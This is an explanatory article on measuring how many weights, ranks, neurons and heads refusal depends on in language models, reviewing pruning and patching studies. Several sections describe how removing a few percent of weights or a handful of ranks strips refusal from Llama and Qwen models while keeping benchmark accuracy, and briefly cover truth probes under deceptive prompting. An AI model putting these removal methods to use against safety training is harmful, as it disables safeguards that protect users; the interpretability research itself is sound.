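# Measuring how much of a network's capacity a safety-relevant behavior occupies

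## What does it mean for a behavior to occupy part of a network's capacity?

Language models learn safety-relevant behaviors during training, along with knowledge and skills. They refuse harmful requests, agree too readily with the user (sycophancy), and under some conditions assert things they internally represent as false (deception). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have tried to measure how much of a network each of these behaviors depends on. They count weights, neurons, attention heads, directions or learned features. A behavior's footprint is the smallest set of these units whose removal or addition changes the behavior by a stated amount. For refusal alone, published footprints range from a single direction to several percent of all weights, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted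 and what they did to the network.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers (hundreds of them in small models, sometimes tens of thousands in large ones), and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector as a residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

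$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part.

The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, working in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get the activations of its neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the stream. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The numbers in all these matrices are the weights, or parameters, which stay fixed while the model runs, whereas activations change with every input.

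Consider a plain textbook transformer with 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 dimensions and heads of 128 dimensions. Leaving aside the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, it has about 6.4 billion weights. A footprint in this model could come in any of these units:

| Unit | How many there are | What one of them is |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.4 billion | one number in a matrix |
| MLP neuron | 524,288 | 8,192 weights, half leading in and half leading out |
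| Attention head | 1,024 | about 2.1 million weights in four matrices |
| Direction in the stream | at most 4,096 independent ones at each depth | a unit vector, with no weights of its own |
| Rank-one component | at most 4,096 per matrix | two vectors and a strength |
| Dictionary feature | as many as the researcher chooses | an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

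Some of these units can be converted into one another. One percent of the neurons in this model is 5,243 neurons, or 0.67% of the weights. Directions can't be converted this way. Projecting one direction out of the residual stream at every layer removes only one of 4,096 dimensions, but it changes the input of every head and every MLP. "One direction" and "one percent of the weights" may therefore both accurately describe the same behavior in the same model.

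### Superposition and fractional capacity

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, where the number of extra features grew as each feature became rarer in the data. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

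If features do share dimensions, then the natural measure of what a feature occupies is a fraction of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of feature $i$, whose vector in the network is $W_i$, as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's vector. The denominator adds up the feature's overlap with every feature, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has $C_i = 1$, which means it has a whole dimension to itself.

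If two features share a single dimension, with vectors $+1$ and $-1$, the numerator for each is 1 and the denominator is $1 + 1$, so each has a capacity of one half. Doubling the length of the first vector changes the capacities to 16/20 and 1/5, or 0.8 and 0.2. Three vectors of equal length, spaced at 120 degrees in a plane, have a capacity of two thirds each. In each example, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions available, which Scherlis and colleagues proved is the maximum. For a small model with quadratic activations, they also derived that training gives a full dimension to the features that matter most to the loss and nothing to those that matter least. Features in between share dimensions if they are sparse enough.

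This is the most literal measure available of how much capacity something occupies, but studies of safety behaviors do not report it. The formula requires a complete list of features with a vector for each, because every feature enters the denominator. Nobody has such a list for a language model, whereas in a toy model the experimenter defines the features. Refusal is also a behavior, not an input feature. It may draw on features for danger, illegality or the tone of a request, and knowing each feature's capacity would not show how much refusal depends on it. Later theory has mostly stayed with small networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) analyzes how features divide capacity in toy models close to saturation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition, and notes that an earlier weight-based figure for dimensions per feature was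 never meant for general use.

### Decodable, necessary, sufficient and exclusive sets

Researchers usually study a behavior by training a classifier on the network's activations or by intervening on the network and observing the effect. The two main interventions are ablation, which removes a component or direction (by zeroing it, replacing it with its average or projecting it out), and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Depending on the method, researchers count the components or directions from which the behavior can be decoded, those it needs, those that suffice to produce it, or those that only it uses.

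Decoding is the easiest method. A linear probe is a simple classifier on activations that predicts, for example, whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the model may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and ranked the same features by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The top 100 features for the probe and the top 100 for the answer had 12 in common. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating an equally small set that ranked high only for the probe flipped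 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features also seem to affect the answer, though less strongly.

Probes can also miss what a behavior uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision transformers that count objects. At middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the count even though probes recovered little from them. At the final layer, probes read the count well from those tokens, but patching them had no effect. A decodable set can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the behavior uses.

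Removal tests what a behavior needs. Let $M$ be a score for the behavior, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components $S$ as

$$1 - \frac{M(\text{with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

and its sufficiency as the fraction of the original score that remains when everything outside $S$ is ablated. Patching offers a version of each test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising, which copies activations from a run without the behavior into a run with it to see what breaks, from denoising, which copies in the opposite direction to see what restores the behavior. They stress that a positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other.

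A set of components can also be necessary for nearly everything the network does. Deleting the matrix that turns tokens into vectors would end both refusal and coherent text. To measure whether a set is used exclusively for one behavior, Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, the effect of an intervention on the target behavior divided by the sum of its effects on that behavior and a list of control behaviors. Suppose an ablation lowers the refusal score by 0.6 and each of two control scores by 0.1. Its specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With ten such controls, the same ablation on the same network would have a specificity of 0.375. A claim of exclusive use therefore depends on which other behaviors were tested.

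### Why redundancy changes the count

A network with a redundant unit shows the difference between necessary and sufficient units. Suppose two units each write the value 1, and the behavior fires when their sum is at least 1. Ablating either unit alone leaves a sum of 1, so the behavior survives, and a researcher who tests units one at a time will report that none is necessary. Ablating both stops the behavior, so the smallest set whose removal destroys it has two members. Either unit alone can produce the behavior, so the smallest sufficient set has one. The correct count for this network is therefore zero, two or one, depending on which of these definitions is used.

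If the threshold rises to 2, the counts swap, so producing the behavior takes both units and removing either one stops it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the point by treating the connections inside a network as logic gates. The smallest set of connections that reproduces a behavior contains every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The reverse holds for the smallest set whose removal destroys the behavior. Because any one input to an OR gate is enough to activate it, searches for the smallest reproducing set can return different sets on different runs, and two correct sets could have no connections in common.

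Trained language models contain this kind of redundancy. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three heads that normally supply the name lowers the model's margin for the correct answer, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. The formula above therefore gives these three heads a necessity of 11%. Eight backup heads compensate for their loss, and ablating all eleven together has 1.9 times the effect of the sum of their individual ablations.

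Researchers disagree about why the backups compensate. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the primary heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that ablation only removes this opposition. In four larger models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions tested responded linearly to the main signal, as a fixed coefficient would predict, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. On both accounts, counting components by ablating them one at a time can understate what they contribute.

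Patching can instead overstate a component's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved for an idealized network that patching a component changes the output by the difference between the component's values on two inputs, whereas ablating it changes the output by the component's absolute value on one input. Neither quantity bounds the other. Suppose the threshold is 1 and both of the units above write 0 on some input. Copying in a 1 from another run for either unit switches the behavior on, so each unit looks decisive under patching, although ablating either one alone never switches the behavior off.

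Finding the smallest sufficient set is also hard in practice, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, too many to test. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved for models of biological circuits that this problem is in a class with no known efficient general solution. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who use patching typically don't claim to have found the smallest set. A smaller set than the published one may pass the same test, so the published number is best read as an upper bound.

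### Rank, stable rank and explained variance

Some footprints count the independent directions in a matrix, such as a weight matrix, a fine-tuning update, or a table of activations. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. As *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) explains, small perturbations can easily change the rank, so practitioners often set small singular values to zero before counting, or use the stable rank instead. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines the stable rank as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and shows that it lies between 1 and the rank.

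A matrix with singular values 10, 2, 1 and 1 has rank 4. The squares of these values sum to 106, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 1.06. Another common measure counts the components needed to reach a given share of that sum, often called the energy (or the explained variance, when the matrix holds centered data). One component accounts for 94%, enough for an 80% threshold. Two reach 98.1% and three reach 99.06%, so a 99% threshold requires three. The matrix's dimension is therefore 4, 3, 1.06 or 1, depending on the rule. Adding a fifth singular value of 0.001 raises the rank to 5 but barely changes the stable rank.

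Researchers have started using stable rank to study refusal, for instance in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026). The paper's appendix includes the caution that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one doesn't change its rank but can raise or lower its stable rank, by a factor of at most the square of the invertible matrix's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value). Stable rank therefore depends partly on where in the network researchers measure it.

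A more basic limit is that energy measures a component's size, which need not track its influence on behavior. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the ablation that flipped answers removed on average only 5.7% of the residual-stream vector's length. An 80% rule could therefore discard the component that determines whether a model refuses.

### What a footprint figure must state

A claim that refusal occupies one percent of a network can't be checked or compared with similar claims without more detail. It first needs a unit, because one percent of the neurons, one percent of the attention heads and one percent of the weights are different amounts of the network.

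Saying that a behavior occupies part of a network's capacity also leaves the intervention unspecified. Consider a neuron whose activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input. Zeroing it is a large change that may break something downstream, while replacing it with its average does almost nothing, so the neuron can count as part of the footprint under zeroing but not under averaging. Ahmad and colleagues treat zeroing, averaging and swapping in another input's activation as the same intervention at different strengths, which the experimenter usually has not chosen. Other interventions act on different objects. Pruning permanently sets chosen weights to zero, and steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs.

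The size of the change in behavior matters just as much. If removing 10 neurons lowered a model's refusal rate from 98% to 60%, and removing 200 lowered it to 5%, the footprint could be reported as either 10 or 200 neurons, depending on the threshold. Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding, which is a reason to always report the threshold and, where possible, the whole curve of refusal rate against neurons removed.

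Finally, researchers must report what the intervention preserved along with the figure, because a badly damaged model may also stop refusing. They therefore check utility, meaning performance on ordinary benign tasks, and the strictness of the check affects the count. Tiwari and colleagues required the model to keep answering either True or False, and it always did, but a model could pass that test and still have lost the ability to write a paragraph. Broad benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and fluency are a stricter test. A behavior's separability is how far researchers can remove it before those scores fall. A small footprint does not guarantee separability, because the few components involved may also support many other abilities.

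## How many weights and ranks does refusal depend on?

Later papers often cite figures of 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks for refusal. Both come from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Wei and colleagues searched Llama-2-chat, a family of open models from Meta, for the smallest set of weights that contribute only to safety. They reasoned that a small set might explain why jailbreaks and light fine-tuning undo safety training so easily. Their paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so its neuron counts can't be compared with counts of MLP neurons.

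Their method scores every weight (or every rank) by how much it matters when the model refuses, excludes those that also matter when the model answers benign requests, and removes the rest from the model to test whether refusal disappears.

### Scoring single weights: SNIP and Wanda

Wei and colleagues borrowed two scores from research on making networks smaller. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, devised one to prune image classifiers before training. In the version for refusal, the score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is

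$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\right|,$$

where $x$ is a harmful request paired with a refusal, and the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log-probability that the model gives to that refusal. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight therefore estimates how much the loss would change if the weight went to zero.

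A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.1, because setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the refusal less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, zeroing the weight would make the refusal more likely, but the score would be the same because SNIP takes the absolute value. SNIP therefore finds weights that influence refusal in either direction. It also estimates the effect of removing each weight alone, so two weights that can replace each other may both score low.

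The Wanda score needs no gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, defined it as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

the size of the weight times the norm of the input that it multiplies, taken over many tokens. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 0.1 and 1 and input norms of 50 and 2. The scores are 5 and 2, so the smaller weight matters more to the neuron's output. Sun and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring weights to compress a model, whereas Wei and colleagues wanted the highest-scoring ones, and measured the inputs only on the tokens of the response. Wanda estimates the change in the output of one matrix. A weight can score high on it even if nothing later in the network uses that output to decide whether to refuse.

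For both scores, Wei and colleagues ranked each weight only against others in the same row of a matrix, meaning those that feed the same output. Selecting the top 5% therefore takes 5% of every row in every layer. This method spreads the selected weights evenly through the network, so their spread is not evidence about where refusal happens.

### Scoring ranks: ActSVD

A matrix can also lose a whole direction of its output. Wei and colleagues proposed ActSVD for this purpose. They collected the inputs $X$ that a weight matrix $W$ receives while the model writes refusals, computed the outputs $WX$, and took the singular value decomposition of those outputs. If the columns of $U$ are the $r$ strongest output directions, then

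$$\widehat{W} = UU^\top W$$

is the rank-$r$ matrix that best reproduces the outputs, which they proved from a classical theorem on low-rank approximation. A decomposition of $W$ alone would order directions by how strongly the matrix could respond to an arbitrary input. ActSVD orders them by what the matrix produces during a refusal.

The paper calls each component $U_iU_i^\top W$ a rank. Deleting a rank removes the matrix's output along one direction and can slightly change every entry in the matrix. Removing 2.5% of the ranks is therefore different from zeroing 2.5% of the weights.

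### Removing what benign tasks also need

Refusing a harmful request requires general abilities, such as understanding the request and writing a grammatical reply. To separate these abilities from safety, Wei and colleagues calculated the same scores on a utility dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety.

For weights, they used a set difference. If $S^s(q)$ is the top $q$% of weights for refusal and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$% for utility, the safety-critical set is

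$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p).$$

Suppose that in a row of 100 weights, the top five for refusal and the top five for utility share three weights. The set difference contains the other two refusal weights. The sizes that Wei and colleagues report for the 7B model imply that taking the set difference discarded between a third and slightly over half of the top refusal weights when the same top percentage was used for refusal and utility.

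Directions rarely coincide exactly, so for ranks they used an orthogonal projection instead. Let $\Pi^s$ project onto the output directions that matter most for refusal, and $\Pi^u$ onto those that matter most for utility. They subtracted from each matrix

$$\Delta W = (I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W.$$

In a two-dimensional example, the main utility direction is $(1, 0)$, the main refusal direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the matrix outputs $(8, 6)$, which lies entirely along the refusal direction. Deleting that direction would leave $(0, 0)$, which removes the utility component too. The projection subtracts only $(0, 6)$, leaving $(8, 0)$. This protects utility as far as the chosen utility directions capture it.

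### What removal did to Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues ran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat models with harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, using 420 for scoring and 100 for evaluation. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the typical refusal phrases on a list. They measured success with ordinary prompts and under two kinds of attack. One adds an optimized string to the request, and the other samples several responses and succeeds if any of them contains no refusal phrase.

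Utility was the average accuracy, with no examples in the prompt, on six benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), and ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (mostly school science). The intact 7B model scored 0.58. The table gives the range over the best threshold combinations the paper lists for this model.

| What they removed from the 7B model | Attack success, ordinary prompts | Attack success, repeated sampling | Average accuracy |
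|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 0.9% of weights, by set difference | 0.06–0.21 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.54–0.58 |
| 2.0% to 3.0% of weights, by set difference | 0.70–0.92 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.51–0.53 |
| At most 6 ranks per matrix, by orthogonal projection | 0.65–0.71 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.57–0.59 |
| At most 96 ranks per matrix, by orthogonal projection | 0.67–0.68 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.59 |

The number of weights that refusal depends on varies with whether the model is tested under ordinary prompts or under attack. With less than 1% of its weights removed, the 7B model still refused most harmful requests under ordinary prompts but failed to refuse them under attack. Ending most refusals under ordinary prompts required removing 2% to 3% of the weights, or roughly 130 to 200 million. In the 13B model, removing 1.5% to 2.2% raised attack success under ordinary prompts to between 0.86 and 0.98, with accuracy between 0.53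 and 0.55.

The 2.5% rank figure is an upper limit, since Wei and colleagues compared updates of fewer than 100 ranks out of 4,096. Removing at most six ranks per matrix, or 0.15%, weakened refusal about as much as removing up to 96. Across seven matrices in each of 32 layers, that is still as many as 1,344 directions. In the 13B model, refusal was harder to weaken without losing accuracy. Four of the five listed combinations, with at most 120 of 5,120 ranks removed, reached an attack success of only 0.30 to 0.41 under ordinary prompts. The fifth reached 0.91, but its accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.60 to 0.62 for the others.

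To check the scores, Wei and colleagues also pruned the weights scored as least important for refusal. Pruning 10% of the 7B model's weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5, whereas pruning the lowest-scoring weights left accuracy largely stable and made the model slightly harder to attack. The scores are therefore informative about importance. The gain in safety is less certain, because pruning the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made the 13B model easier to attack.

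### Why the 3% is not everything that refusal uses

Wei and colleagues also removed the top-scored refusal weights without the set difference. Refusal disappeared completely, but average accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the top refusal rank from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. Three of the six benchmarks offer two answers and the other three usually offer four. Guessing would therefore score about 0.375, so these models had lost essentially everything that the benchmarks measure.

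The weights that matter most for refusal are thus largely weights that the model needs for everything, and the set difference deliberately excludes them. The remaining 3% are refusal weights that did not rank as important on one particular utility dataset, at a threshold where average accuracy stayed above 0.5. This figure measures how separable refusal is from utility. The full set of weights that refusal depends on is larger, and its size cannot be determined from this experiment.

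The result depends heavily on how much accuracy loss is allowed. The intact model scored about 0.2 above chance, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.51 loses a third of that margin. Among the listed sets of weights that kept accuracy at 0.55 or higher, none raised attack success above 0.21 under ordinary prompts. Removing ranks, by contrast, raised attack success to around 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. In the 7B model, at least, refusal was easier to separate by output direction than by individual weight.

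Whether the remaining weights appear to serve only refusal depends on which other abilities researchers test. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of pruning to newer models, then asked them to recognize harmful requests and explain the harm. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, correctly labeled 99% of harmful requests before pruning but only 18% afterward, and the quality of its explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. Some of these explanations attributed the harm to a request's spelling or its cost. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead began labeling benign requests as harmful, with the rate rising from 2% to 63%. The six benchmarks that Wei and colleagues had used would have missed this damage, because average accuracy on them changed by only about 0.02 in either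 model.

The data used for scoring also affects what the count measures. Wei and colleagues scored weights on complete refusals and, separately, on just the opening judgment, such as an apology, and the resulting sets performed about equally well. Many of the weights the set difference isolates may therefore be involved in starting a refusal, which is consistent with a test that looks for refusal phrases.

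### Later counts of the same behavior

The original figure has held up when remeasured with this method. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the weight measurement on the 7B model with a different utility test. Removing 2.95% of the weights ended most refusals and lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 47.1%, while removing fewer weights had smaller effects.

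That count has not held up as the smallest possible. Orgad and colleagues, who mainly study the much smaller set of weights behind harmful answers, compared the original procedure with one that keeps the sign of the SNIP score. Their version selects weights that suppress harmful answers and ignores those that promote them. Keeping the sign also changes the average over examples. If a weight helps refusal by 0.1 on one request and hurts it by 0.1 on another, its average score is 0.1 with absolute values but zero with signed values, so the signed score favors weights with a consistent effect.

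The original procedure removed about 2,600 times as many weights. If it took 2.6% of a model, the signed version would take 0.001%, or 80,000 weights out of 8 billion. Yet removing the smaller sets lowered refusal rates further and cost less accuracy on trivia questions:

| Model | Measure | Intact | Original procedure | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate on harmful requests | 85% | 11% | 6% |
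| | Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Refusal rate on harmful requests | 100% | 19% | 4% |
| | Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Orgad and colleagues checked for missing refusal phrases and also used a classifier that scores how specific and usable a harmful answer is, from 0 to 1. Both pruned versions of both models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, so the models were answering harmful requests, not producing incoherent text. However, the signed version did not preserve every ability better than the original procedure. In the Llama model, the quality of explanations of harm fell from 4.6 to 3.0 under the signed version and to 3.8 under the original procedure. In the Qwen model, the original procedure damaged explanations more.

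The smaller set is not the core of the larger one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets had an overlap of only 0.02%. This is less strange than it looks. If refusal works like an AND gate, two sets with almost no weights in common can each end it by breaking different steps. It does mean that no single list of weights deserves to be called the refusal weights. The list also shifts with the harmful requests used for scoring, as Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*

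Most of the weights that the original procedure selects are unnecessary for weakening refusal. Orgad and colleagues pruned only the selected weights inside a run of consecutive layers. In all three models they tested, pruning those in a run covering 11% to 16% of the layers weakened refusal as much as pruning the whole set did. Since the procedure selects weights fairly evenly across layers, this restriction alone would cut the count by a factor of roughly six to nine.

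### Heads that detect harm do not isolate refusal

Wei and colleagues compared their method with linear probes. They gave the 7B model 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions, recorded the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads, and trained a probe on each head's output to tell the two kinds of instruction apart. Over half of the probes exceeded 95% accuracy on held-out instructions. The least accurate probe reached 78%, and the least accurate of the 1,600 probes for the 13B model reached 74%.

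They then pruned between 10 and 300 of the best-scoring heads. At any level of benchmark accuracy, attack success was lower than with the set difference. As with the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues analyzed, whether a concept could be decoded from a component was a poor guide to whether the behavior depended on that component. Counting the heads from which harmfulness can be decoded would have put the footprint of refusal at more than 500 heads, half of the model's attention heads.

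Many heads in the 7B model may have reached high accuracy, and so passed the test, because they carry information about vocabulary. The harmful instructions came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, and the two differ in wording as well as in harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes of this kind learn instruction patterns and trigger words, and that simple methods based on short word sequences perform about as well.

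The pruning comparison has its own weakness because it changes two things at once. The set difference picks individual weights and protects utility, while head pruning deletes about two million weights at a time without protecting utility. Some of the gap may therefore come from removing whole heads rather than from the probe. Wei and colleagues also did not compare the best-scoring heads with randomly chosen ones. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used such controls in GPT-2 small and found that five heads had a larger effect on a copying task than random heads or heads from the same layer, but the evidence that they were specific to that task was still not robust. The probing result is good evidence that decodability is a poor guide to dependence, but it is weak evidence about how many heads refusal needs.

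### Where safety and utility overlap

To see which parts of the network mix safety with utility, Wei and colleagues measured the overlap in each matrix of the 7B model. For weights they used the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

with the top 5% of refusal weights as $A$ and the top 5% of utility weights as $B$. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Two sets of equal size that share half of their members have an index of one third, while two random 5% samples would have an index of about 0.03.

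For ranks they compared the 100 strongest output directions on each dataset, using the subspace similarity

$$\phi(U^u,U^s) = \frac{\lVert (U^u)^\top U^s\rVert_F^2}{\min(\mathrm{rank}\,U^u,\ \mathrm{rank}\,U^s)}.$$

The numerator adds up the squared overlaps between every utility direction and every refusal direction. With one direction of each kind, as in the two-dimensional example above, the numerator is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Two random sets of 100 directions among 4,096 would score about 0.02.

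Both measures of overlap were lower in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. Wei and colleagues concluded that MLP layers keep safety and utility more separate, which would also help explain why pruning attention heads isolated refusal poorly. The agreement between two different measures makes this contrast more credible, although it comes from one model. The absolute level of overlap is harder to interpret because a weight's score on both datasets depends partly on its size, so a large weight tends to rank high for both refusal and utility whatever it does.

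In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether safety has its own directions in weight space. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, and extracted the strongest directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the math improvement than keeping the part along random directions, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. When they instead fine-tuned on a mixture of the two and deleted the part along the extracted directions, math ability and harmfulness fell together.

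These results fit the finding that deleting the top refusal rank ruins a model, since in both cases the strongest directions serve general abilities. They do not refute the six-rank result, because Ponkshe and colleagues examined changes made by fine-tuning and did not first project out the directions that matter for utility. The six-rank removals subtracted only the part of the six strongest refusal directions in each matrix that the strongest utility directions did not cover. Their effect suggests that even the strongest refusal directions contain something fairly specific to refusal.

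## How many neurons and attention heads carry refusal?

Researchers have counted the MLP neurons and attention heads that refusal depends on, as well as the individual weights. Their neuron counts range from about 50 to about 20,000. The largest count comes from an experiment that copies safe behavior into a model that lacks it, and the smaller ones come from experiments that remove refusal.

### Copying safety training neuron by neuron

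In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, three open models with about 7 billion weights each. They first trained each model to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then to prefer the less harmful of two answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Both stages only rescaled the activations of MLP neurons and left the original weights unchanged. Each neuron therefore has the same input and output directions in the SFT and DPO models, so its activations can be compared between the two.

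To rank the neurons, they let the SFT model answer 200 prompts from a safety dataset and ran both models over those answers. The change score of neuron $i$ is

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\mathrm{SFT}}(t)-a_i^{\mathrm{DPO}}(t)\right)^2},$$

where $a_i(t)$ is its activation at token $t$ and $T$ is about 40,000 tokens. A neuron whose activation differs by 0.2 on a quarter of the tokens, and not at all on the rest, scores 0.1. Only 876 of Llama 2's roughly 350,000 neurons scored higher than that.

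Chen and colleagues then patched neurons into the SFT model, starting with the highest-scoring. For each token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far, copied its activations for the chosen neurons into the SFT model, and had the SFT model produce the next token. A separate model rated the finished answers, with lower ratings for safer ones. The table gives the ratings on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, after patching 20,000 neurons. The last two columns give the share of the gap between the SFT and DPO models that patching closed on BeaverTails and on a second test set, HarmBench. These shares were calculated from the published ratings.

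| Model | 20,000 neurons as a share of all | SFT | SFT, patched | DPO | Gap closed, BeaverTails | Gap closed, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report that 20,000 neurons recover over 90% of the DPO model's safety. For Gemma, this is true only if recovery is the ratio of the score with those neurons to the DPO model's score (12.6 to 13.6), which ignores that the SFT model already scored −8.2. As a share of the safety added by safety training, recovery exceeds 90% for two of the three models on one test set.

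The ranking is reliable. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. Patching sets of 20,000 from further down the ranking had much less effect than patching the top set. Five training runs with different random seeds produced sets that overlapped by more than 95%.

The number 20,000 is an upper bound, because nobody tested which of the neurons could be dropped. The patched values also come from a complete DPO model, so a neuron in a late layer carries over the effects of earlier neurons outside the set. Many of these neurons also affect helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness, about 15,000 of the top neurons were the same. Copying the helpfulness model's activations into those shared neurons made the safety model more helpful and less safe in all three families. Developers usually fine-tune all the weights, and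 this experiment does not measure how many neurons that would involve.

### Testing neurons against controls

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for neurons that refusal depends on in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 2 to 32 billion weights. The team defined neurons more broadly than usual. Current MLPs multiply two sets of activations together, and the team counted each set separately and also counted the outputs of the attention layers. This gave about a million candidates per model.

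Li and colleagues first screened the neurons with a probe. They trained it to separate harmful requests that the model had refused from harmless ones that it had answered, to keep it from simply learning the vocabulary of harmful requests. They kept the roughly 2,000 neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average, then ran a causal test on the 500 highest-ranked.

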